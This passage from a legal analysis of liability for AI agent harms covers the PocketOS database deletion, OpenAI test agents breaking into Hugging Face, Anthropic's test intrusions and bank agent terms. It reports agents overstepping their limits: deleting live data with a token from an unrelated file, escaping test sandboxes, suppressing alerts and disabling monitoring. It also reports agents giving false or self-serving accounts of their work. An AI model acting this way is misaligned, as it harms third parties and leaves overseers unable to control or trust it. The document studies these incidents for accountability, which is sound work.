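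A driver who takes back full control from Autopilot is in a different position from McGee. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McGee pressed the accelerator by no more than 20%, and both sides in his case agreed that at least part of Autopilot stayed engaged.

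Tesla objects that any safety feature, even a seatbelt, makes a few drivers reckless while protecting many others. If manufacturers have to pay for the harm reckless drivers cause, they may remove the feature. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls such liability an "innovation tax". The worry is reasonable for rules that restrict every driver. If Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, barring it from county roads could lead to more deaths, and Tesla says the plaintiffs never showed that the restriction would make driving safer overall. But locking out one driver after his twenty-third strikeout would not have restricted careful drivers.

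The Chamber's brief also cites an article about why most consumers ignore warning labels. If most consumers do ignore them, more warnings would not have helped McGee, but it is also hard to see why the existing warnings should protect Tesla.

### Approval prompts for software agents

Many software agents ask the user to approve certain actions before taking them. Suppose the bookkeeping service in the invoice example had asked the property manager to approve the $100,000 payment. If the prompt included a warning that the account was new and that its name closely resembled an existing supplier's, a manager who clicked "yes" without checking should bear most of the fault. But if it was the fortieth prompt that morning and contained only the question "Pay this invoice?", the click would be weak evidence that the manager had supervised the service.

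Supervising a payment agent can be easier than supervising a car, because a payment can usually wait an hour for an answer. The service can let routine bills through and ask only about unusual ones, so that the manager still pays attention to its prompts. But supervision is harder in another way, because the manager may see only what the service displays, whereas McGee only had to look through the windscreen. If the service doesn't show that an account is new, its provider can't fairly blame the manager for missing it.

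Approval logs could serve the same purpose as McGee's strikeouts. If a user approves every request within a second, the service has good reason to think that nobody is reading the requests. It could then hold large payments to new accounts until someone has phoned the supplier. If it just keeps accepting the approvals, it is in much the same position as Tesla, which let McGee reset Autopilot by shifting into park. A manager who switches the prompts off after a specific warning has a much weaker complaint against the service.

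The building's owner never sees these prompts, just as Benavides and Angulo never saw Tesla's warnings. Under several liability, a prompt that moves fault from the service to the manager can still cost the owner money if the manager cannot pay.

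## PocketOS: an agent's confession and its suppliers' terms

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a small company's live database without asking anyone, the kind of mistake that an approval prompt should catch. When the founder asked why, the agent wrote a confession. The confession got much of the attention, but responsibility for the loss depended on the precautions of four companies and on the contracts between them.

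### Nine seconds and a lost weekend

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the day after it happened, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was both deployer and user, because it had given the agent its access and its task. Anysphere was the developer of the agent, and Anthropic of the model. The rental firms were third parties.

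On 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single command. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the volume, which held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using, along with its recent backups.

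The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and renters arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

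By 27 April it had done so, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), so the lasting harm was much smaller than Crane first feared. But PocketOS and its customers had already done the emergency work, and no published account mentions compensation for it. Crane said he had contacted lawyers.

### What each company could have done

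Crane blamed two suppliers, Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. He had a good case on the delete command. Railway kept a volume's data for 48 hours if a customer deleted it from the dashboard, in case they changed their mind, but erased it at once if a program sent the same instruction. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. Yet Railway's chief executive told Crane that what had happened "1000% shouldn't be possible".

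Railway soon gave programs the same 48-hour window, announcing the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). A fix that takes about a week usually costs little, and the cost of a precaution matters a great deal when a court decides whether a company took reasonable care. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making repairs. They may allow it as evidence that the precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

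It is harder to say who was at fault over the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete a database. He complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. That was too strong, because Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that tokens could be limited to one workspace or one project. But Railway admits that Crane's mistake was easy to make, since the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and the easiest route produced the broadest one.

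PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, as Crane pointed out. A business whose customers cannot work without its database should check where its backups are stored. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite, but Crane did not know about them, so he could not have relied on them. PocketOS could also have kept the token out of any file that the agent could read.

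Anysphere's safeguard in Cursor consisted mostly of instructions to the model to avoid destructive commands, and PocketOS had added rules of its own. A model usually follows such instructions, but nothing forces it to. Cursor could instead have blocked any command that deletes remote data until a person approved it. Crane lists earlier failures, including one in December 2025 in which an agent kept running commands after the user had typed an instruction to run nothing, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug". If his list is accurate, Anysphere had notice of the problem, much as Tesla had notice of McGee's strikeouts.

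Anthropic's part is the hardest to judge. It could have trained the model more thoroughly to stop when a task seemed to require a password nobody had given it. People outside the company can't easily tell how much this would have helped, or how often the model stops when it should. An undo window works however the model behaves, which is a good reason to expect more from the host. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor when it reported the recovery.

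### What a $20 subscriber could recover

If Railway had not found the data and PocketOS had sued Anysphere, the contract would have been the first obstacle. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Anysphere added a statement on 19 June 2025 that users bear all the risks of Cursor's suggestions. According to a summary by the contract tracker ConductAtlas, the version of the contract that took effect on 13 January 2026, which apparently applied in April, made users solely responsible for evaluating and acting on generated code.

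Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in September 2026, are more detailed, though some of the wording may be newer than the deletion. Anysphere provides the product "as is" and disclaims every warranty, including fitness for a particular purpose. Under a clause specifically about agents, users who let Cursor run code automatically, without a person's review, assume "all risks", including data loss, and are solely responsible for safeguards and monitoring. Crane did not say whether PocketOS had allowed this. If it had not, Anysphere could still rely on the general clause about suggestions, but it would have to argue that a command the agent ran by itself was only a suggestion.

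Anysphere also limits what it will pay if it is liable after all. It excludes indirect losses such as lost profits and goodwill, even when its own negligence caused them. For everything else, the most a customer can recover is the amount paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. Cursor's Pro plan cost $20 a month in 2025, according to FinTech Weekly's *Cursor Faces Backlash Over Pro Plan Pricing Shift*. At that price:

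- a customer of six months or more has paid $120, so the cap is $120;
- a customer of three months has paid $60, so the $100 minimum applies.

PocketOS was using the most expensive model and may have paid much more. Anysphere's liability to a firm that spent $500 a month would be capped at $3,000. To recover even that, the customer would have to prove that Anysphere was at fault and that the contract does not exclude that kind of loss. One of the earlier incidents on Crane's list involved a loss of $57,000. A Pro subscriber with a loss of that size could recover at most about 0.2% of it.

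Caps like this have a reasonable defence. A company that charges $20 a month cannot insure every customer's database, whose value only the customer knows, and Anysphere states that it would not offer the service without the limits. The customer can also make a backup for much less than it would cost Anysphere to cover the loss. But the cap is the same whether Anysphere was careful or careless, so the company's main reason to spend more on safeguards is its reputation.

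A less sweeping contract is possible. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, as OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* confirms, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX's AI company, SpaceXSI, has separate terms for consumers and businesses, and it is unclear whether either set now governs former Cursor customers. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) disclaim all liability for "Agentic Actions", which include running code, changing files and dealing with financial institutions. But both the consumer terms and the business *Terms of Service* (2026) lift the cap on the company's liability in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

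| Terms | Who answers for the output or actions | Most the supplier will pay | Exception for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, September 2026 | User | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None stated |
| SpaceXSI, consumers | User | Total payments or $100, whichever is greater | Yes |
| SpaceXSI, businesses | Customer | Twelve months' fees | Yes |

All three sets of terms apply only as far as the law permits, and American states differ on whether a company can limit its liability for gross negligence. Large customers can also negotiate their own terms. For example, Anysphere's standard terms don't apply to a company that has its own master agreement.

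PocketOS reached the model through Cursor, so it probably had no contract with Anthropic covering this use. Without a contract, it would have to sue Anthropic in tort, where courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. The rental firms would have the same difficulty with Anysphere, because they never accepted its terms and lost mainly money and time. Their easier claim would be against PocketOS, which had promised them working software. PocketOS could then have to pay its customers in full but recover from Anysphere only up to the cap.

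### The confession as evidence

The agent began its confession by quoting an instruction never to guess, expletive included. It wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether production used the same volume or reading Railway's documentation. It said it had deleted the volume "on my own" when it should have asked, and concluded that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

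Parts of the confession are easy to check. Railway's records show that the command arrived, and Crane knew that he had not requested it. Other parts are less reliable. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, but deleting a database volume is not a git command. It was sensible to extend the rule to cover the deletion, but the need to extend it means the written safeguards were less complete than Crane suggested. The confession also omitted the agent's use of a token from an unrelated file, which may be the most worrying step.

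The weakest part of the confession is its explanation of why the agent acted. A language model writes a confession as it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far, which by then included the rules, the missing data and a demand to know why. If the earlier steps were still in the conversation, the model could describe them accurately. Its account of its reasons is less reliable, because a model has at best limited access to the process that produced its earlier choices. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The model it studied added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

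The sentence "I guessed that it would be scoped to staging" may therefore be true, but the agent could equally have written it because a remorseful programmer would write something similar. The agent's notes from before the command, if Cursor kept them, would be better evidence, although even those may not match the computation that led to the command. Logs are better still for most purposes, because they record which command the agent ran, when, with whose token and after what approval. Here two companies held separate records, so an investigator could compare them.

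An agent's denial can also be wrong. In *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, a complaint on Cursor's own forum, a user reported that an agent denied deleting files until audit logs showed that it had, then wrote that it must have done so but had no record of why. This is one angry customer's account, but it shows why an investigator should look for the log whether the agent admits or denies the act.

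The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. Its headline, unlike many others, did not lead with the confession. A first-person apology gives readers a culprit they can blame without consequences for anyone. It also makes the event look like a failure of character, even though a 48-hour delay would have made the same failure harmless. Crane did not blame only the agent, since he used the confession to attack Cursor and devoted more of his post to Railway. But he also treated the confession as proof that the safeguards had failed exactly as the agent described, which a text written afterwards cannot establish.

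### Replit's rollback

Nine months earlier, an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database while working for Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent called this a "catastrophic failure on my part", according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025). It also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

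That mistake matters more than the apology, because a customer who believed the agent might have given up on the data or overwritten it while starting again. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Replit, as the operator, publicly took responsibility and changed the product, neither of which the agent could do by apologising.

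Agents have continued to make apologies of this kind. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, then wrote that the database was destroyed and that the fault was its own. Backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September another agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and apologised.

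### What an agent should say about its own responsibility

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how their models should treat mistakes. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take ownership of its choices and errors as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation, and to be honest about what it did and did not do. Anthropic also treats needless caveats as a fault. It asks for particular caution before destructive actions, because that is when stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The PocketOS agent fell short of that standard before it wrote its apology.

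The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec call for a model to volunteer what it has done, including possible errors. In an example close to these cases, a model that has deleted the wrong file should admit the mistake and offer to restore the file. The Model Spec also discourages unnecessary disclaimers and apologies.

Neither document commits the company to pay when its model's output admits a mistake. A Cursor customer could therefore accept terms that made the customer solely responsible, then read on screen that the agent was at fault.

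The best argument for having agents disclaim responsibility is that a customer who takes "I take full responsibility" literally may wait for a remedy that nobody is preparing. The sentence is normally a promise to put things right, but an agent has no money and may not even remember the incident in its next session. Fortune reported that after a Cursor support bot caused an uproar in 2025, Google's former chief decision scientist similarly told company leaders that AI can't take responsibility for its mistakes, "so it falls on you".

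But an agent that writes "I am only an AI and cannot be responsible" creates a different false impression, that nobody caused the deletion. Someone chose the agent's permissions and the agent chose the command, and leaving out either fact makes it harder to find the person who can fix the problem. Routine denial might also make the agent less careful. Anthropic's constitution raises a related worry, that a model trained to give self-protective advice by rote may come to treat covering itself as more important than helping the user. This is a hypothesis about training, and the whole case shouldn't rest on it.

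The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of responsibility. An agent can truthfully write that it caused the deletion and help explain how it happened, but it is in no position to decide who should pay. "I deleted the volume; nobody asked me to" is accurate. "This was entirely my fault" is a judgment about the responsibility of four companies, which the agent made without knowing how Railway had designed its tokens. "Nobody is liable for this" would also be a judgment about their responsibility.

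Suppliers may not welcome even the accurate sentence. If courts treat a chatbot's words as its operator's own, as the tribunal did with Air Canada, a customer's lawyer will try to use an agent's admission against the company that sold the agent. It is unsettled whether that would succeed, but suppliers still have a reason to prefer agents that say little. The customer should therefore get the logs as well as the agent's account, and software can supply the command, the time and the token without involving the model.

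For PocketOS, assuming that Crane's account is right, a useful report could have been this short:

| | Report to PocketOS, 24 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Action** | I deleted a Railway storage volume with one API command. It held the production database and its backups. I have stopped all other work. The command and Railway's reply are in the attached log. |
| **Authority** | My task was limited to staging. Nobody asked for or approved a deletion. I used a token from a file unrelated to the task, and that token still works, so revoke it now. |
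| **What can be undone** | I cannot restore the volume. Railway's documentation describes this kind of deletion as permanent, but Railway may hold other copies, and I have not been able to check. Do not create a replacement volume until Railway has answered. |
| **Whom to contact** | Railway's emergency support first, with the volume's ID and the time of the command. Then the person at PocketOS who is responsible for backups, and the rental firms with bookings tomorrow morning. Send Cursor the log and ask it to preserve its own records. |

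## OpenAI and Hugging Face: the developer as operator

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and given the agents their task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. It could not point to another company's mistake, as each company could after the PocketOS deletion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, notes that several parties more often share responsibility for an agent's act, potentially including the platform the agent runs on and the business it deals with. Here the only other party was Hugging Face, which had agreed to nothing about the test.

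Two lawsuits seek to hold OpenAI responsible, and no court has ruled on either. OpenAI has never denied that the agents were its own, but it disputes that it broke the law. On computer crime, it has a better argument than Air Canada or Google had, because hacking offences usually require a person who knew about the access or intended it.

### The intrusion and the warnings before it

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and went to Hugging Face for data that would raise their scores. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, presumably because the filters would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. OpenAI relied instead on keeping the agents off the internet.

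Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigation found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

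In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with outside advisers and a technical report, which it published on 26 August. The report's main point, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), was that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If the dates in the later lawsuits are right, OpenAI had weeks of notice. According to the lawsuits, agents had reached the internet by 26 May and had taken control of an internal tool on 26 June. OpenAI took that tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

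OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July in their 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the events of May and June, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account for most of the warning signs.

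### A letter from 15 states

The first legal step was a letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general, reported on 4 August in Stan (2026), *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. The letter told OpenAI to preserve every record of the incident, including any notes on escaping the company's controls that an agent had left "for future versions of itself". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* also lists demands that OpenAI protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and that it stop this kind of testing until it can show that the tests are safe. The states suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

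A letter like this cannot make a company stop testing, but it makes deleting anything risky, which matters because OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence, as the bookkeeping service does in the invoice example. MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 24 August that Alabama, one of the 15, had issued a subpoena.

### A lawsuit by a group the agents never touched

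On 29 September a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents.

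Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group sued because Hugging Face was not taking action, for what he called "structural reasons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive had said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", and the two companies presented their response as a partnership.

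LASST therefore had to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI called the intrusion "a serious incident" and said it had taken a series of actions in response, but called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

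### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI Group PBC, the company, and the OpenAI Foundation. The state could sue without having been injured itself. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. The law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and he argues that the tests endangered anyone with a computer on the internet.

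Bonta pleads the facts "on information and belief", which means that the state believes them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI has already acknowledged some of them:

| Subject | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What California alleges beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | OpenAI missed or failed to act on several | The attack was "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI put growth ahead of safety |
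| Monitoring | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Its public assurances about secure, closely watched tests were misleading |
| Other incidents | Its agents entered other outside systems, and it notified the organisations affected | It told the state of more than 80 losses of control in testing but made only 27 public |
| The state's investigation | It has published reports and says it is cooperating | It answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents |

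According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*, the other incidents involve a public library of software, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's most important systems. Bonta cites another OpenAI report, published in early October, that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

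The figure of 80 is the most striking allegation and one of the hardest to interpret, because a "loss of control" could be anything from a break-in to an agent ignoring an instruction on a machine nobody else uses. Bonta attributes the figure to OpenAI, which did not dispute it in its statement to the press. If most of the undisclosed incidents were milder ones, OpenAI had little reason to announce them. The state says it cannot tell whether they were, because OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

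Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly and give up the profits. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who received them, which could make the total far higher. Even so, the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

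Hugging Face would probably get no restitution. Restitution normally returns what a defendant took from somebody, and the agents took data, not money. Unless OpenAI has privately agreed to pay, Hugging Face pays for its own investigation and repairs.

### OpenAI's answer to California

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further cases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards (Boone, 2026, *California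 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic has disclosed intrusions of its own. Tesla made a similar argument when it pointed out that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. Other companies' practices are evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a whole industry can be careless. The argument is also irrelevant to the allegation of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests.

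OpenAI's record since the attack is a better argument. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so a company that has already fixed the problem can argue that a court has nothing left to order. The state says it could not find out whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### Who knew?

If a person had done what the agents did, a prosecutor would have a strong case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. A policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done it, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

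But the offences in that act require a defendant who acted knowingly or intentionally. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that a person acts "knowingly" if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they don't realise it is illegal. According to METR's report, as cited by LASST, some agents wrote in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". This is better evidence than the PocketOS confession because the agents wrote it while they were working, but an agent cannot be a defendant, and its text is not a person's knowledge. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. So there may have been a break-in that no person knowingly committed.

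Lawyers have suggested two ways around this. One is wilful blindness, the rule that people who deliberately avoid learning a fact can count as knowing it. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST relies on this rule as an alternative to actual knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's demanding test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must have believed that the fact was probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so poor monitoring is not enough. Resuming the tests two days after shutting down a compromised tool looks careless, but it is not obviously an effort to stay ignorant.

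The other is recklessness. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, point to a provision of the act that covers anyone who "recklessly causes damage". They think removing safeguards from a capable model with a link to the outside world could qualify. But the same provision requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, so recklessness is enough only for the damage.

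Their precedents have the same limit, because both involve people or companies that meant to put their software on other people's machines, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents off them. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and did more harm than he had planned. In a 2021 case, Porsche sent its customers' cars a software update that allegedly damaged them.

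Alston & Bird's advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sorts the cases by what the person in charge did. Someone who orders an agent to hack is as guilty as someone who hacks with any other tool. Someone who gives a capable agent a vague goal may be guilty if the hacking was foreseeable enough. A conviction is hardest to get when nobody anticipated what the agent would do, unless the operator had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. OpenAI's staff did not direct the attack, but they tested without the usual filters and missed the warnings, so its case has features of the last two situations. No court has yet decided a criminal case of this kind.

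An executive order of 2 June 2026 makes prosecution somewhat more likely. In it, President Trump directed the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, and the order specifically mentions AI agents. But it doesn't change the definition of the crime, so prosecution is no easier. England has a similar obstacle, because section 1 of its Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya ask whether negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should also be an offence.

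This gap is narrower than the one Matthias described. It affects criminal punishment, and there are good reasons not to convict people for something they did not know was happening. The gap would be much more troubling if the victim also could not recover its losses.

### Why civil claims are easier, and when they are not

In a negligence claim, a company that did not foresee a harm can still be liable if a careful company would have foreseen it. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports legal experts' view that suits over rogue agents would most likely be negligence claims, and that each new incident makes the next one easier to call foreseeable. Hugging Face would be the natural claimant, although courts' reluctance to award damages for purely financial losses might be an obstacle. Product liability, which the Tesla plaintiffs used, fits less well because nobody had bought these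 agents.

California's claims avoid the problem in a different way. Bonta accuses OpenAI of acting "knowingly" in the sense that, he says, it knew its models were dangerous, so he does not have to prove that anyone there knew the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. Knowledge of the danger is much easier to prove, because by his account OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

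Some civil claims still depend on knowledge, however. The federal act lets victims sue for losses, but only if somebody violated the act. LASST has a similar problem. It argues that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" because it broke California's own hacking statute, which applies to a defendant who "knowingly" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. LASST also cites a new California law against blaming an AI system's autonomy, which should stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, and not the company, did it. But OpenAI may still be able to accept the agents' actions as its own and argue that nobody at the company knew about them. LASST's other claim, that the company's practices were unfair, does not depend on whether anyone knew.

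*Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, argues that the law often requires a party to have some knowledge of another's wrong before it must answer for it. When an agent acts alone, the company is too far removed from the act to meet that requirement. The paper proposes looking at the system's design instead. If a developer builds a system with a high risk of misbehaving, the misbehaviour is "the very materialization of the risk" and does not break the chain of responsibility. This is convincing for negligence, where the wrong is creating an unreasonable risk. It helps less with a hacking offence, because a person can create a risk without knowing that it has come about.

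One court has already applied hacking law to an agent in a civil case. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts, and won a preliminary injunction. The judge relied on the fact that the visits continued after Amazon had withdrawn permission, and did not require a human to have directed each one. But Perplexity knew where its browser was going, so the case offers little guidance on a company that has lost track of its agents. The injunction is also on hold while Perplexity appeals.

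### Anthropic's disclosures and the Philadelphia tip

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search its past tests. It found the intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, as Cohen and colleagues report, so they might never have found out without the search.

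Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration". It had told the models that they had no internet access, but some test environments were connected. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributes the intrusions to human error and describes them as less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. The count had risen to four by the time Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which also criticised the models. It found that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. Both explanations leave responsibility with Anthropic, which configured the tests and trained the models.

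A smaller incident in July drew a sharper response. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

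Neither company caught these actions as they happened. OpenAI learned what had happened from the victim, and Anthropic found its first three intrusions only because a competitor's announcement prompted it to check.

### Disclosure as an answer

A company that publishes an account of what its agents did has met part of its duty to explain, but it has not compensated anyone. OpenAI's report, however good, does not reduce Hugging Face's costs. Publishing did make OpenAI easier to sue, because LASST built much of its case on the reports that OpenAI published and commissioned.

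That is also an argument against suing, because if candid reports become evidence, companies may write less candid ones, and incidents that the victims never noticed may stay hidden. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, since a documented risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But the same record could prove that the company knew the risk, so a cautious lawyer might prefer not to have it. Legislators could weaken the incentive to keep quiet by making incident reports compulsory.

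Voluntary disclosure replaces accountability when the company decides which questions to answer. OpenAI chose the week that METR and Redwood examined, and if Bonta is right, it also chose which 27 of more than 80 incidents to make public. A subpoena removes that choice, so the dispute over OpenAI's response to Bonta's subpoena may matter more than the wording of any apology.

What disclosure can achieve also depends on the harm. The Philadelphia police had treated the tip as spam, so they needed no compensation, but they did need to know promptly that it was false in case a detective took it seriously. Anthropic was about two months late in telling them.

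## Bank terms that make customers bear an AI agent's losses

In the autumn of 2026 several large American banks told customers they would have to bear the losses if an outside AI agent misused their accounts. The banks hold the money and carry out the agents' instructions, so they are a further party alongside the developer, the deployer and the user. Their terms concern other companies' products, unlike Anysphere's, which limit what it pays when its own product fails. Federal law restricts the banks' terms. It protects customers fairly well when a thief steals a password from an agent, but poorly when the agent buys the wrong thing.

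### What the banks changed

The banks first tried to keep agents out. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents active in customers' accounts. Banking Dive notes that some of these agents log in with the customer's password, so a bank has trouble telling them from the customer. Albu's (2026) *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* reports that Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase all announced restrictions that month. Citi still lets customers share read-only account information through certain providers.

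A ban does little if the bank cannot recognise an agent, so the banks also changed their terms to decide who pays when an agent gets into an account. In November, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement, which cautions customers against using them. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as "authorized by You", even when the agent acts against the customer's instructions. It does the same if the login leaks from the agent to somebody else, and it disclaims any obligation to investigate. The caution is a warning, because a customer can act on it by keeping the password private, while the other terms deny liability.

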